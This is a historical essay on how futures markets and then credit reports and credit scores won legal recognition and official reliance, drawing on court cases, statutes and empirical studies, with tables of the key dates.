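Before 1905, courts judged futures contracts by whether the parties had really intended to deliver. In *White v. Barber* (1887), a customer tried to recover money that his broker had paid out to settle wheat sales in Chicago, arguing that both of them had been gambling. The U.S. Supreme Court found that the broker had not understood the sales as gambling and that they were lawful. The intention test encouraged such claims because a losing customer might recover his money by saying he had never intended delivery.

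The U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. Christie Grain* (1905) went further. The Board had sued two firms for using its quotations without permission and accused them of running bucket shops. Their main defence was that the Board itself ran the greatest bucket shop of all. An Illinois act of 1887 had outlawed places where people pretended to buy and sell grain with no intention of delivering it, and members settled at least three quarters of the trades in the Board's grain pit without delivering any grain. The firms argued that if the pits were illegal, anyone could freely use the Board's quotations. One federal appeals court accepted this argument and another rejected it.

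Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the majority opinion in the Board's favor. He defended speculation by competent people as "the self-adjustment of society to the probable", which could even out prices and prepare a country for shortages. He admitted that incompetent people ruined themselves by copying the competent ones, but thought a simple ban would do harm and not work. He also pointed out that Illinois had chartered the Board in 1859, presumably expecting it to deal in future sales, and had let the charter stand.

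On delivery, Holmes answered that "set-off has all the effects of delivery." In the example above, the warehouse receipt goes round the ring and ends up with D, where it started. Members could therefore sign contracts in good faith even though they knew they would very likely settle by paying differences. Holmes treated the Board's collection of quotations as legally protected, much like a trade secret. He added that it would deserve protection even if it recorded illegal acts, since crime statistics can be property too.

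Justices Harlan, Brewer and Day dissented. The best argument for their side had already persuaded the Eighth Circuit appeals court. Illinois distinguished sales from bets by whether the parties intended to deliver, and people who know beforehand that they will settle most of their trades without grain do not intend to deliver. A contractual right to demand wheat looks like a formality if hardly anyone uses it, and should not be enough to make a bet count as a sale.

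Holmes does not fully meet this objection. He shows that set-off is a harmless way to end a contract, but the Illinois act concerned what traders intended when they made the contract. A better answer is that the right to delivery affected the futures price even when nobody used it. A holder of May wheat could insist on real grain, so the futures price had to stay close to the price of grain when May came. A bucket-shop customer could not demand grain from anyone, and his bet had no effect on the price, so bucket shops only used the information that the exchange produced.

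The decision also gave less legal protection to the public than to the Board's members. In *Dickson v. Uhlmann Grain Co.* (1933), a dispute between a grain firm and its customers in Carrollton, Missouri, the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that valid contracts between members did not make the firm's separate contracts with its customers valid.

### The exchange and its regulator

Grain prices collapsed after the First World War, and in 1921 wheat was 47 percent below its peak. Farmers blamed short sellers, who sell grain they do not yet have. In August 1921 Congress passed the Future Trading Act, which let the Secretary of Agriculture approve exchanges as "contract markets" and put a tax of 20 cents a bushel on grain futures traded anywhere else. In May 1922 the Supreme Court struck the Act down in *Hill v. Wallace* because Congress was using a tax to force exchanges to accept regulation.

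Congress passed nearly the same rules again that September in the Grain Futures Act of 1922. The Act relied on the federal power over interstate commerce and banned trading outside approved exchanges instead of taxing it. An approved exchange had to keep records for inspectors, stop false market reports, prevent manipulation and admit farmers' cooperatives. The Board sued again, and twenty-two economists, including Irving Fisher, swore that futures usually steadied prices. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Act in *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. Olsen* (1923). The Court accepted that traders settled most futures by set-off, but held that manipulating futures could disturb the price of grain moving between states.

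Saleuddin, who worked in the Board's archive, argues that the 1922 Act was weak by design, although the government appeared to have imposed it on an unwilling exchange. He also argues that the agency enforcing it served the industry for much of the next decade. The introductory chapter of his later book, *The Interwar Coming of Age of Modern Futures Markets, Institutions and Governance*, opens with a 1922 letter from the Board's secretary to its directors. The secretary told them that the legislation was as favourable to futures as it could be, and that the industry had in effect written it in private with the government.

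The Board went to court to overturn the law it had supposedly written, which is an obvious problem for this account. Saleuddin argues that the members were badly divided, and that the Board's leaders struggled to stop them from rebelling against rules that would help them. That is plausible, but a secretary writing to his own directors has a motive to exaggerate what he achieved for them. The letter is strong evidence that the Board influenced the Act, but weaker evidence that it was the main author.

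Whoever wrote it, the Act gave the state information about the market for the first time. From June 1923 clearing firms had to report every large trader's position daily. Traders complained that this frightened off big buyers and depressed prices, and the Secretary of Agriculture suspended the reports in 1927 and again in 1932. During the second suspension, wheat, corn and oat futures fell to record lows. (It was the worst of the Depression, so this proves little, but it can't have helped the complaint.)

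Saleuddin credits studies of these data with making futures respectable and shaping the Commodity Exchange Act of 1936, which extended federal rules to cotton, eggs, potatoes and other goods. Even with the data, experts disagreed about how strict the rules should be. *Clashing Analyses of Speculation and the Early Regulation of US Futures Markets* (Berdell and Choi, 2018) describes how Working collaborated with the regulator's statisticians but rejected the tighter trading rules the agency wanted in the 1930s.

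### What happened when governments banned futures

Most of the political dispute was about whether speculation made prices less stable. Working observed that sound reasoning can lead to either answer, depending on what one assumes about speculators. Jacks's theory has this problem. He compares two models of a crop market. In the model without futures, producers correct only part of their last mistake. If they expected $1.00 and the price turned out to be $1.40, they might expect $1.20 next time. In the model with futures, everyone makes the best forecast that the available information allows. Prices vary less in the second model for nearly all plausible parameter values, as one would expect, since it assumes better forecasts.

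His historical evidence is more useful. He compared the prices of the actual goods before and after futures trading began in sixteen markets, from Chicago wheat in the 1850s to Jakarta rubber in the 1980s. He measured how widely prices varied around their average, how much they moved from month to month, and whether their seasonal pattern changed. Over five-year periods, the average monthly movement was smaller with futures in thirteen of the sixteen, and he reports smaller seasonal swings in all of them.

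But other things changed as well. The average monthly price movement of New Orleans cotton fell from 6.8 percent to 3.3 percent, but the "before" period starts in 1866, just after the Civil War. Jacks admits that this kind of comparison is unsatisfying and turns to bans, which remove a market that already exists.

**Berlin, 1897 to 1900.** After a bad harvest in 1891, German landowners and their allies in parliament campaigned against speculation in grain. The Exchange Act of 1896 banned grain futures from January 1897. Parliament relented early in 1900, and trading resumed that April. Jacks finds that the average daily movement in Berlin wheat prices rose from 0.34 percent in the three years before the ban to 0.52 percent during it, and fell to 0.38 percent afterwards.

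The Spanish-American War took place in the middle of the ban, so Jacks also compares individual war-free years and uses Liverpool and New York as a check. When the ban began, price variation rose by less than 2 percent in Berlin and fell by about 3 percent in Liverpool and 13 percent in New York. When trading resumed, variation fell by 29 percent in Berlin and rose in the other two cities. The reopening is much stronger evidence than the start of the ban, because the change in Berlin was large and in the opposite direction from the other cities.

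The threat of a ban may have damaged the market before the ban took effect. Bohl, Pütz and colleagues (2021), in *Information transmission under increasing political tensions*, found that Berlin futures prices gradually lost their lead in reflecting new information between 1887 and 1896, as the political dispute grew. If the threat of a ban caused this, the years just before it are a poor example of a healthy market.

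In January 1903, Austria passed a law banning grain futures, and Vienna's last futures prices appeared on 9 April. The city has had no grain futures market since. *Strangling Speculation* (Wurm, 2021) compares Vienna with Budapest, which was in the same empire and traded the same kinds of grain but kept its futures. Wurm measures the gap between the lowest and highest price of actual grain each day, over about six months on each side of the ban.

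In Vienna the average gap for rye widened from 0.21 to 0.23 crowns. In Budapest it narrowed from 0.28 to 0.19. Wurm's method subtracts one change from the other, on the assumption that Vienna would otherwise have followed Budapest:

(0.23 − 0.21) − (0.19 − 0.28) = 0.11 crowns.

Her full estimates are 0.107 for rye, 0.078 for wheat and 0.020 for oats. As a second check, she uses corn, which had no futures market in Vienna by then. The daily gap for corn narrowed.

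But most of the effect for rye comes from Budapest, where the gap shrank by 0.09 while Vienna's grew by only 0.02. If rye prices in Budapest became steadier for some local reason, the estimate is far too high. Wheat prices in Vienna also varied less in the six months after the ban than before it. Wurm suggests that Viennese wheat traders got their information from Budapest futures. The evidence of harm to business is clearer. Newspapers reported that producers were avoiding the Vienna market and selling directly in the provinces.

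The Chicago Mercantile Exchange traded onion futures from 1942. Two traders, Vincent Kosuga and Sam Siegel, manipulated the contract for March 1956, which fell from nearly $2 a bag to 15 cents. Congress held hearings and in August 1958 passed the Onion Futures Act, which still bans trading in onion futures. A Senate committee blamed futures for "severe and unwarranted fluctuations" in onion prices, although the Department of Agriculture had already told Congress that prices had been slightly steadier with futures than before them.

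In 1963 Working compared onion prices again, this time for February and March, when the stored crop runs low and prices are most erratic. Prices moved by $1.50 or more in those months in 54 percent of the years before there was an active futures market, in two of the nine years with one (22 percent), and in two of the four years after the ban (50 percent).

Defenders of the ban cite Johnson's *Effects of Futures Trading on Price Performance in the Cash Onion Market* (1973) for the opposite finding, that onion prices were more stable in the 1960s than ever before. A 2009 post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem repeated a version of this claim from Wikipedia and admitted that the blogger had not read Johnson. A summary by Jesse (1973), which the Department of Agriculture published in the same month as Johnson's study, reports no difference in price behaviour before, during and after futures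 trading, and Jacks also reads Johnson as finding no effect. Both claims can be true, because prices may have been stable in the 1960s for reasons other than the ban.

Jacks's figures for onions support different conclusions depending on the period. In the year after the ban, the average monthly price movement rose to 25 percent from 16 percent. Over five years it hardly changed, at 20 percent compared with 19, and prices varied less around their average than before. The ban may have disrupted prices briefly, but a lasting effect in either direction is hard to find. Taken together, the bans provide no evidence that futures made prices more volatile, and moderate evidence, mostly from Berlin, that futures made them steadier.

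Working argues that Congress ignored its own experts because too few members thought onion futures were useful. The exchange had described hedging as a way to avoid risk, so hedging looked unimportant when members heard that onion dealers hedged only some of the time. The dealers hedged when they expected prices to fall, which was sensible but harder to explain. Some large dealers also wanted futures banned, because they traded onions in private and the weaker party could learn from a public price what the onions were worth.

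In *Sound Speculators*, Lubinski and Rischbieter (2020) find a related conflict in Germany and British India, where disputes over futures were as much about which groups could use the market as about trading without delivery. Calling something gambling can be a respectable way to attack a rival, and people who profit from private knowledge have a reason to oppose any institution that makes that knowledge public.

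### The five dates

| | United States |
|---|---|
| First operation | 1865, formal trading rules in Chicago |
| Demonstrated usefulness | 1900, the end of the Berlin ban (1877 and 1963 are alternatives) |
| Legal recognition | 1905, *Christie* |
| Official reliance | 1922, the Grain Futures Act |
| Social acceptance | After 1964, and incomplete |

The Act of 1922 counts only loosely as official reliance, because it made approved exchanges the only lawful place to trade but did not require the government to use their prices. The date for social acceptance is a guess. Working wrote in 1963 that many people had thought futures were as firmly established as commercial banking, yet the Senate voted to ban potato futures the following year. The reversals are easier to date. Berlin's lasted three years, the one for American onions has lasted 68 years so far, and Vienna's was permanent.

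The lag depends heavily on when futures first proved useful.

| Usefulness dated from | Lag to 1905 | Lag to 1922 |
|---|---|---|
| 1877, regular prices that merchants elsewhere soon used | 28 years | 45 years |
| 1900, Berlin with and without futures | 5 years | 22 years |
| 1963, Working's onion comparison | −58 years | −41 years |

The 1963 date is ruled out because only evidence available at the time counts, and Holmes could not have seen it. The 1877 date is stronger, because merchants chose to use Chicago's prices when they were free to ignore them. But this shows that the prices were popular, and nobody had yet compared a market with and without futures. Berlin supplied that comparison, and American consuls were reporting on it by 1900. Counting from 1900 to 1905 gives a lag of five years, which makes the law look quick, although by 1905 the Chicago market had been operating under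 legal doubt for forty years.

The end date of the lag is also debatable. The Supreme Court called some Chicago wheat sales lawful in 1887, and using that decision instead would shorten every figure in the middle column by 18 years. *Christie* is the better end date because most futures ended in set-off, and the 1887 decision had not approved contracts whose parties expected from the start to settle that way.

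## Credit reports and credit scores

Unlike a futures price, a credit report describes a particular person or firm, and a bad one can ruin them. The early credit agencies therefore had more to fear from libel law than from gambling law. Outside auditors who publish bad findings about AI developers may face the same problem. American agencies began selling reports on merchants in the 1840s. About a century later, lenders began using a formula to judge ordinary borrowers, and the main legal objection became discrimination.

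### The Mercantile Agency

In the 1830s, New York wholesalers sold cloth on credit to shopkeepers hundreds of miles away and had few ways to find out who would pay. Letters of recommendation were little help. One customer arrived in the city with a dozen of them, but one of the letter writers had separately sent a warning about him. *The Untold History of Transparency* (Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage, 2014) takes this story from an 1861 essay.

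Lewis Tappan, a textile merchant and anti-slavery campaigner whose business had failed in the panic of 1837, opened the Mercantile Agency in New York in 1841. Correspondents around the country, many of them lawyers, mailed him reports on the merchants in their towns. The lawyers often did this without pay because they expected the agency to send them debts to collect. Clerks copied the reports into ledgers, and a subscriber considering a sale to a distant shopkeeper could ask for the entry on him. Tappan had 133 subscribers by August 1841, according to Bunk's *Rate the Room*, and 280 by 1844, according to PBS. The agency had offices in eighteen American cities by 1861, according to the Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Mercantile Agency*.

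Tappan advertised a free test of his reports. A merchant could bring a list of customers who had failed to pay since 1841 and see what the agency had recorded about each one at the time of the sale. The test was poor evidence of accuracy, because an agency that called everyone a bad risk would have passed it. A fair test would also have included customers who paid. Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage cite a modern study that compared the agency's published ratings from 1875 to 1877 with business failures up to 1884, and found that the ratings predicted failure only some of the time.

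Many people thought the business was disreputable even if the reports were accurate. In 1851 a *New York Times* correspondent called it "evil speaking for the sake of gain." Thomas Francis Meagher compared the agencies to the Spanish Inquisition in an 1876 book, and in 1896 William Yates Chinn called them credit spies. Chinn had managed an office for Tappan's agency, by then called R.G. Dun, and the firm said Meagher was also a former employee.

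Their complaints had some basis. In 1890 the Minter brothers, merchants in Sedalia, Missouri, took their legal work away from a lawyer named William Parmerlee, who boasted that he would have them "under the ground in 90 days". Parmerlee was also the local correspondent for Bradstreet, Dun's main rival. He sent it damaging reports on the Minters, and their creditors began calling in their loans. The brothers sued Bradstreet but did not win until 1903.

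### Libel and qualified privilege

In the nineteenth century, anyone who wrote that a merchant was insolvent could expect to pay damages for libel unless he could prove the statement was true. Honestly believing it was no defence, and neither was only repeating what he had heard.

The main exception was qualified privilege, which protects an honest statement to someone with a proper interest in hearing it. Suppose a wholesaler asks a banker about a shopkeeper who wants goods on credit, and the banker wrongly answers that the shopkeeper is bankrupt. The shopkeeper can win a defamation suit only by proving malice, for example by showing that the banker knew the answer was false. But if the banker prints the same statement in a newspaper, he loses this protection because most readers have no dealings with the shopkeeper.

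Tappan's business was somewhere between the two. He answered private questions from people with money at stake, but he charged a fee, employed a staff of clerks and served hundreds of subscribers.

In July 1848 Tappan's credit agency recorded in its books that John and Horace Beardsley, merchants in Norwalk, Ohio, had been sued, and that John's wife had reportedly filed for divorce. New York suppliers refused them some goods. The brothers traced the report to Tappan and sued him. In *Beardsley et al. v. Tappan*, heard in the federal Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York, Judge Betts told the jury in 1851 that such agencies saved merchants money and tended to promote business, and that he saw no objection to the fee. The law might have protected Tappan if he had personally told an interested merchant what he knew. But he had put the report in a book that was open to his clerks,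 who had no proper interest in the Beardsleys. The jury awarded $10,000, about a quarter of an agency's average yearly profit.

No large agency could operate under that rule, because its owner would have had to read every letter and answer every customer himself. Betts replied that people ingenious enough to invent the system could find a lawful way to run it, or else the agencies would need legislation. In 1867 Justice Nelson refused Tappan a new trial. He feared that legalising agencies run in this way would place some merchants under "an organized system of espionage and inquisition" for the benefit of others, although he admitted that refusing might harm a lender's right to inquire. In *Tappan v. Beardsley* (1870), 22 years after the report, the Supreme Court overturned the verdict without discussing privilege, because the jury should not have heard the record of the divorce case.

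By then the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, had taken a more practical view in *Ormsby v. Douglass*, decided in January 1868. A subscriber who held a promissory note endorsed by Ormsby had asked the agency about him. The agency's owner refused to put anything in writing but reluctantly read out or repeated what his books contained, including an accusation of crime. The court held that the answer was privileged, so Ormsby had to prove malice, and he could not. The information was in the agency's books, as it had been in Tappan's case, but this time that did not defeat the privilege.

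Three years later, the same court, the New York Court of Appeals, limited the rule in *Sunderlin v. Bradstreet* (1871). Bradstreet printed its ratings twice a year and sent out weekly corrections, about 10,000 copies of each. One correction damaged a firm called Sunderlin. The court held that the correction was not privileged because few recipients had any interest in Sunderlin's credit. Bradstreet had printed the ratings in cipher, but this made no difference because every subscriber had the key.

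### Who could see a report

A statement that an agency could lawfully make to a subscriber in person could now be libellous in print, and this affected what the agencies sold. They offered subscribers confidential answers to particular questions, a printed reference book that graded thousands of firms, and printed notification sheets that updated the book. When Dun had bad news about a firm, its sheet often gave only the firm's name and the words "call at office". Subscribers soon understood what the words meant, but it was hard for a firm to sue over them.

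The reference books were cautious too. Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage looked up about 140 businesses in Columbus, Ohio, in Dun's book for July 1886. Only 12 percent had the lowest grade, "Limited", and all of those were tiny firms, so the grade was hardly an insult. Subscribers therefore had to ask privately for the information they most needed, and the merchants it described usually never saw it.

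Most other courts drew the same line as New York. In 1882, federal circuit courts in Maryland and the Eastern District of Arkansas protected confidential answers in *Trussell v. Scarlett* and *Erber & Stickler v. R. G. Dun & Co.* Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage looked at published American cases from 1851 to 1916 that settled whether such answers were privileged. They found that judges treated confidential answers as privileged in nine of eleven cases and printed ones in none of seven. The two exceptions were decisions by the supreme courts of Georgia in 1886 and Idaho in 1914, which refused to protect even confidential answers.

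Dun's lawyers knew that the printed products had no protection, so the firm made lawsuits hard to win. A plaintiff had to prove that someone had read the report, and the readers were normally subscribers. Dun would demand a list of the plaintiff's witnesses, remind those witnesses that their contracts required secrecy, and warn that they would be liable for its losses if they testified. Of 43 disputes with a known outcome, mostly from the 1880s and 1890s, 14 ended on technicalities, plaintiffs dropped 13, and Dun settled 12 for an average of $250. Plaintiffs had asked for an average of $22,400. The other four went to judgment, and Dun lost the two that concerned its notification sheets.

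Earlier historians, including Rowena Olegario, argued that American courts had come to accept the agencies by the 1880s. Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage reply that this account began with lawyers who worked for or favoured the agencies. They are convincing about the printed ratings, because the agencies chose carefully which cases to fight and still lost every time. But they give too little weight to *Ormsby*. Confidential answers remained central to the business, and courts accepted the agencies' position on them in nine of eleven cases, which looks a lot like legal acceptance.

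The agencies failed to win wider recognition. In 1890 South Dakota required them to register and deposit $50,000 with the state. Dun argued that it was an instrument of interstate commerce, like a railway or a telegraph, and that only Congress could regulate it. The state's supreme court ruled that information was not an article of commerce, and in 1893 the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the decision without giving reasons.

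### Macintosh v. Dun

Outside the United States, a credit agency could be liable for defamation even when it answered a subscriber in confidence. Dun's Sydney office sent a subscriber a damaging report on Macintosh, a firm of ironmongers, and a jury awarded the firm £800. The High Court of Australia held in 1906 that the report was privileged, but the Privy Council in London, then Australia's final court of appeal, reversed that decision in June 1908.

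Lord Macnaghten's judgment for the Privy Council in *Macintosh v. Dun* (1908) was based on Dun's motive. Privilege existed for the general interest of society and covered people who spoke from duty or in defence of their own affairs, whereas Dun supplied information for profit. That information might come from gossip, dismissed servants or disloyal employees, and Macnaghten thought that accuracy "may be bought too dearly". He knew that American courts had decided otherwise but did not follow them. A newspaper report headed *Mercantile Reports* said opinion in Sydney was divided over whether the agencies could continue operating.

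Eight years later, the House of Lords protected a similar report in *London Association for Protection of Trade v Greenlands Ltd* (1916). The association had about 6,000 members, who paid a guinea or more a year and could each make ten free inquiries. It did not trade for profit, and the Lords treated its secretary as the confidential agent of the member who had made the inquiry.

The distinction is not very convincing, because a traders' club can be as careless as a company. The London association got its false report from a debt collector in Hereford whom it paid sixpence an inquiry, and the jury found that he had acted with malice. But Macnaghten did identify a real problem with selling information about other people. An agency competes by finding out more than its rivals, which benefits its customers, while the person under investigation suffers from any mistake. The American rule did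 little about this beyond punishing malice.

### How past loans become points

A mercantile report was largely one correspondent's opinion. Lenders to ordinary households also relied on opinion until the middle of the twentieth century, and they disagreed about what mattered. When researchers asked 126 bankers which facts about a borrower were important, apart from income, the answers showed "amazing variation", although some of them differed only in wording. The economist David Durand describes the survey in *Scope and Purpose of the Study* (1941), part of a book for the National Bureau of Economic Research. He collected records of about 7,200 loans from 37 lenders and compared the repaid loans with those that had gone badly.

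Durand (1941), in *How Risks Can Be Studied*, illustrates the method with 100 good and 100 bad loans from a New England bank, sorted by how long the borrower had been in the same occupation. The last column below adds points, calculated as 20 × log₂(good ÷ bad). This follows a common modern rule, which Durand did not use, that each additional 20 points doubles the odds of repayment.

| Years in occupation | Share of good loans | Share of bad loans | Good ÷ bad | Points |
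|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | 22.2% | 30.0% | 0.74 | −9 |
| 3 to 6 | 19.2% | 30.0% | 0.64 | −13 |
| 6 to 10 | 13.1% | 18.0% | 0.73 | −9 |
| 10 or more | 45.5% | 22.0% | 2.07 | +21 |

A scorecard does this for several facts and adds up the points. In an invented example, 60 percent of good borrowers have a bank account but only 30 percent of bad ones do. Having an account then adds 20 points. Lacking one subtracts 16, because 40 percent of good borrowers and 70 percent of bad ones have none.

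Suppose also that 2 percent of the bank's loans go bad, or 49 good loans for each bad one, and that every applicant starts with 200 points. Someone with twelve years in the same job and a bank account scores 200 + 21 + 20 = 241. The odds of repayment are 49 × 2.07 × 2, or about 203 to 1. Someone with four years in the job and no account scores 200 − 13 − 16 = 171, and the odds are about 18 to 1. The chance of a bad loan is about 0.5 percent for the first applicant and 5.3 percent for the second.

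The lender still has to choose a cut-off. If a good loan earns $10 and a bad one loses $200, the lender breaks even at 20 good loans for each bad one, which is about 174 points on this scale. It should accept the first applicant and refuse the second. Another lender that borrows more cheaply or charges higher interest might reasonably accept both.

Adding the two sets of points in this simple version partly counts the same thing twice, because people with steady jobs are also more likely to have bank accounts. Real scorecards avoid this by estimating the weights of all the facts together.

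Durand calculated that there was less than one chance in a hundred that the differences in job tenure between good and bad borrowers were a coincidence. But a bank that insisted on ten years in the same occupation would have lost more than half of its good customers. His measure of how well a single fact separated good loans from bad ran from 0 to 100, and job tenure scored 23.5. The highest score in the study was 46, for the size of the down payment on a new car, and most facts scored below 20.

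He also had no data on people whom lenders had turned away. A fact might look useless among accepted borrowers only because loan officers had already used it to reject the worst applicants. To learn about rejected applicants, a lender would have to lend to some of them as an experiment and accept the losses. But the screening also makes one of his results more impressive, because if job tenure still separated good loans from bad among approved borrowers, loan officers had not made full use of it.

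### Fair Isaac

The engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded Fair, Isaac and Company in California in 1956 and began selling scorecards two years later. *Manufacturing scorecards, manufacturing scores* (Poon 2007) traces the work to a small finance company in Louisiana. The first commercial scorecards were printed on sheets of cardboard, and a clerk could add up the points by hand (Poon 2007, *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*). Making a scorecard was harder, because the company had to collect old applications from a lender's offices, and it hired housewives to turn the paper files into data.

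Lenders were slow to adopt credit scoring. According to Integra Credit's *When Was the Credit Score Invented?*, a lender's marketing page and a weak source, the founders approached 50 large lenders in 1958 and persuaded one. The department store Montgomery Ward followed five years later. In 1964 the economist Paul Smith wrote in *Measuring Risk on Consumer Instalment Credit* that people widely recognised the advantages of statistical scoring but had made relatively little use of it. No law prevented lenders from using it. But a custom scorecard was expensive, and its use implied that a clerk could do part of an experienced loan officer's job.

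### The laws of 1970 and 1974

The first controversy was over the files that credit bureaus kept on ordinary consumers. In the 1960s some of these files included gossip about drinking, housekeeping and sexual behaviour, and consumers had no general right to know what was in theirs. Congress responded in October 1970 with the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A bureau could now supply a report only for a permitted purpose, such as lending, insurance or hiring. It had to tell consumers the substance of their files, investigate disputed entries and drop most bad debts after seven years. A lender that refused someone because of a report had to name the bureau that supplied it.

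The permitted purposes resemble the old test of who had a proper interest in a merchant's credit. The Act also blocked most suits for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence over information that consumers learned through its disclosure rules, unless the information was false and had been supplied with malice or intent to injure. Congress thus gave consumer bureaus a protection that Dun had never fully won in court, and in return required them to tell consumers what was in their files.

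The Act did not cover reports on businesses. In 1985, in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders*, the Supreme Court upheld a $350,000 award against Dun's successor for wrongly telling five subscribers that a Vermont builder was bankrupt.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex or marital status in lending decisions, at a time when lenders often ignored a wife's income. Amendments in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, and receipt of public assistance income.

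Age was a difficult case because it predicts repayment fairly well. The Federal Reserve's rule, which took effect in March 1977, allowed a scoring system to use age only if the system was "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound". The lender had to build it from data on recent good and bad applicants, design it to judge creditworthiness, follow accepted statistical methods and keep checking that it worked. Even such a system could not count age against anyone aged 62 or over. A loan officer who relied on personal judgement could not mark an applicant down for age at all.

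The law did not let lenders use every fact that predicted repayment. A trial formula in Durand's book gave women 0.40 points and men none, with a pass mark of 1.25. The 1974 Act barred lenders from using those points, even though they were based on data and favoured women.

Lyn Thomas argues in *A Survey of Credit and Behavioural Scoring* (2000) that the equal credit laws ensured the complete acceptance of credit scoring, because they outlawed discrimination that lenders could not justify statistically. This overstates what the law allowed, since no statistics could justify counting an applicant's race or sex. But the laws did give lenders a strong reason to buy scorecards. A lender with a scorecard could show that it had treated every applicant by the same formula, while a loan officer accused of prejudice had only his word. The 1977 rule also gave statistical systems a privilege that human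 judgement lacked.

The Act of 1970 was mainly about limiting harm, and it came too early to endorse scores, which few lenders were using. The 1977 rule both limited harm and endorsed scoring, because it defined an acceptable scorecard and required lenders to retest it. Cost also mattered. Credit cards brought lenders millions of small applications, which computers could by then process cheaply, so scoring would probably have spread without the law, though more slowly and with less checking.

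### One score for every lender

A custom scorecard worked only for the lender whose loan data was used to build it. In 1989 Fair Isaac introduced a general score that it calculated from a credit bureau's file alone, so any lender could buy it. According to the company's myFICO site, the bureaus wanted an industry standard because they had difficulty interpreting and comparing their reports. All three national bureaus offered Fair Isaac's scores by 1991, according to SI Prep's *Founder of FICO, William Fair ’39 brought data analysis to credit scores*. The scores usually range from 300 to 850 and depend most on whether people have paid on time and how much they owe.

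Mortgage lenders adopted FICO scores when Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the two federally chartered private companies that bought most of their loans, asked them to. Freddie Mac made its request in July 1995. Lenders were to give applications a basic review if the score was above 660, a fuller one if it was between 620 and 660, and to be particularly cautious if it was lower. Fannie Mae followed that October. Federal loan programmes moved more slowly. The Business of Government published a report urging them to adopt credit scoring because the government often failed to collect on its loans.

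The decision gave Fair Isaac's FICO score a very strong position. For about thirty years, lenders generally needed one to sell a loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, even after the three credit bureaus launched a rival, VantageScore, in 2006. In 2018 Congress ordered a process for approving competing scores, and in 2022 Fannie and Freddie's federal regulator approved VantageScore 4.0 and a newer FICO model. In July 2025 the regulator announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 instead of the older FICO score. Fair Isaac responded in October with a plan to sell scores directly to the firms that assemble mortgage credit reports. Its 2026 price was $10 a score, or $4.95 plus $33 if the loan went through. Equifax, a co-owner of VantageScore, offered that score for $4.50.

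Rival scores should lower prices, but if a lender can choose whichever score makes a borrower look safer, the buyer of the loan learns less from it. The bond market has had a similar problem because issuers can choose among rating agencies.

### The Federal Reserve's test

In 2003 Congress asked the Federal Reserve Board to find out whether credit scores were accurate and whether they hurt particular groups. Lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so credit files do not contain it. For its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects on the Availability and Affordability of Credit* (2007), the Board matched a national sample of about 301,000 anonymous files from the bureau TransUnion to Social Security records, which gave race, sex, age and place of birth. About 232,000 of the people in the sample had both of the commercial scores it tested. The Board then checked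 who fell seriously behind on a debt over the next eighteen months, to the end of 2004.

Among black, white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers alike, people with higher scores were less likely to fall behind on payments. But the groups had very different scores. On a scale where 50 is the middle of the population, one of the scores averaged about 54 for white people, 55 for Asians, 38 for Hispanics and 26 for black people. Differences in income, age and neighbourhood could explain only part of the gap.

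A credit score can be equally accurate for two groups and still lead a lender to refuse one group more often. If 2 percent of people with high scores and 10 percent of people with low scores default in both groups, the score is equally accurate for both. But if 80 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second have high scores, a lender that accepts only high scores will refuse 20 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second.

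The Board also asked whether facts in the file were acting as a substitute for race. It rebuilt its own scoring model using only white borrowers, so that no fact could earn points just by identifying race. The new scores were nearly the same, and the Board concluded that the model was not using other facts as a substitute for race. The length of a credit history did partly act as a substitute for age, because the two are closely related. Recent immigrants also had somewhat lower scores than their later payments justified, because their short histories made them look like young borrowers.

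### Discrimination, opacity and error

The argument about discrimination continues despite the Board's finding. On average, black borrowers fell behind slightly more often than their scores predicted, so the scores did not exaggerate the risk of lending to them. Critics reply that past discrimination in jobs, housing and lending left black families with less savings to cover a missed pay cheque, and that a score based on missed payments carries this disadvantage into the next loan. The Board's test showed that the formula was not a disguised measure of race, but it could not rule out the critics' explanation. Defenders of scoring answer that loan officers saw the same missed payments and could add their own prejudices. That is a good reason to prefer scores to unaided judgement, but it does not help families who would be refused under either method.

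Another complaint was that applicants could lose points on a scorecard for things unrelated to how they handled money. In *Credit Scoring Systems* (1982), the marketing professor Noel Capon attacked the industry for "brute force empiricism" because some systems used facts such as an applicant's postcode simply because they correlated with default. The law required statistical soundness but not an explanation. A general score partly answers this objection because it uses borrowing and repayment history and leaves out address and occupation.

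Credit reporting stayed opaque for longer. The 1970 Act gave people access to the substance of their files but not to a score, and in 1996 Congress stated that bureaus need not disclose one. Fair Isaac began selling consumers their own scores in 2001. A 2003 law gave everyone a free yearly report, and since 2011 a lender that turns someone down because of a score has had to reveal it. The exact formula is still secret. Fair Isaac argues that publishing it would help rivals and let borrowers manipulate their scores. Secrecy is easier to accept when outsiders can test the results, as the Federal Reserve did, but ordinary borrowers can't run such tests themselves.

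Errors are the most practical problem. In a study the Federal Trade Commission sent to Congress in 2012, 1,001 consumers checked their reports from the three national bureaus with expert help. About a quarter found at least one error that might matter. After disputes, 13 percent of all participants saw a score change, and about 5 percent moved into a better risk class, which could have qualified them for a cheaper loan. Most reports were arguably good enough for lending, but 5 percent of the roughly 200 million people with credit files is about 10 million people, who mostly have to find the mistakes themselves.

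### The five dates

| | Mercantile reports, United States | Consumer scores, United States |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 1841 | 1958 |
| Demonstrated usefulness | 1851, when even a hostile court accepted the benefit to merchants | 1964, when the advantages were widely recognised (1941 is an alternative) |
| Legal recognition | 1868, *Ormsby*, for confidential answers only | 1977, the Federal Reserve's rule |
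| Official reliance | No clear date | 1995, through Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae |
| Social acceptance | About 1890, among creditors | About 2000, among lenders |

Confidential reports on merchants took 17 years to win legal recognition. Printed ratings still lacked the same protection in 1916, 65 years after 1851. Dating the reports' usefulness to 1851 favors the agencies, because Judge Betts was describing a convenience and nobody had properly tested the reports.

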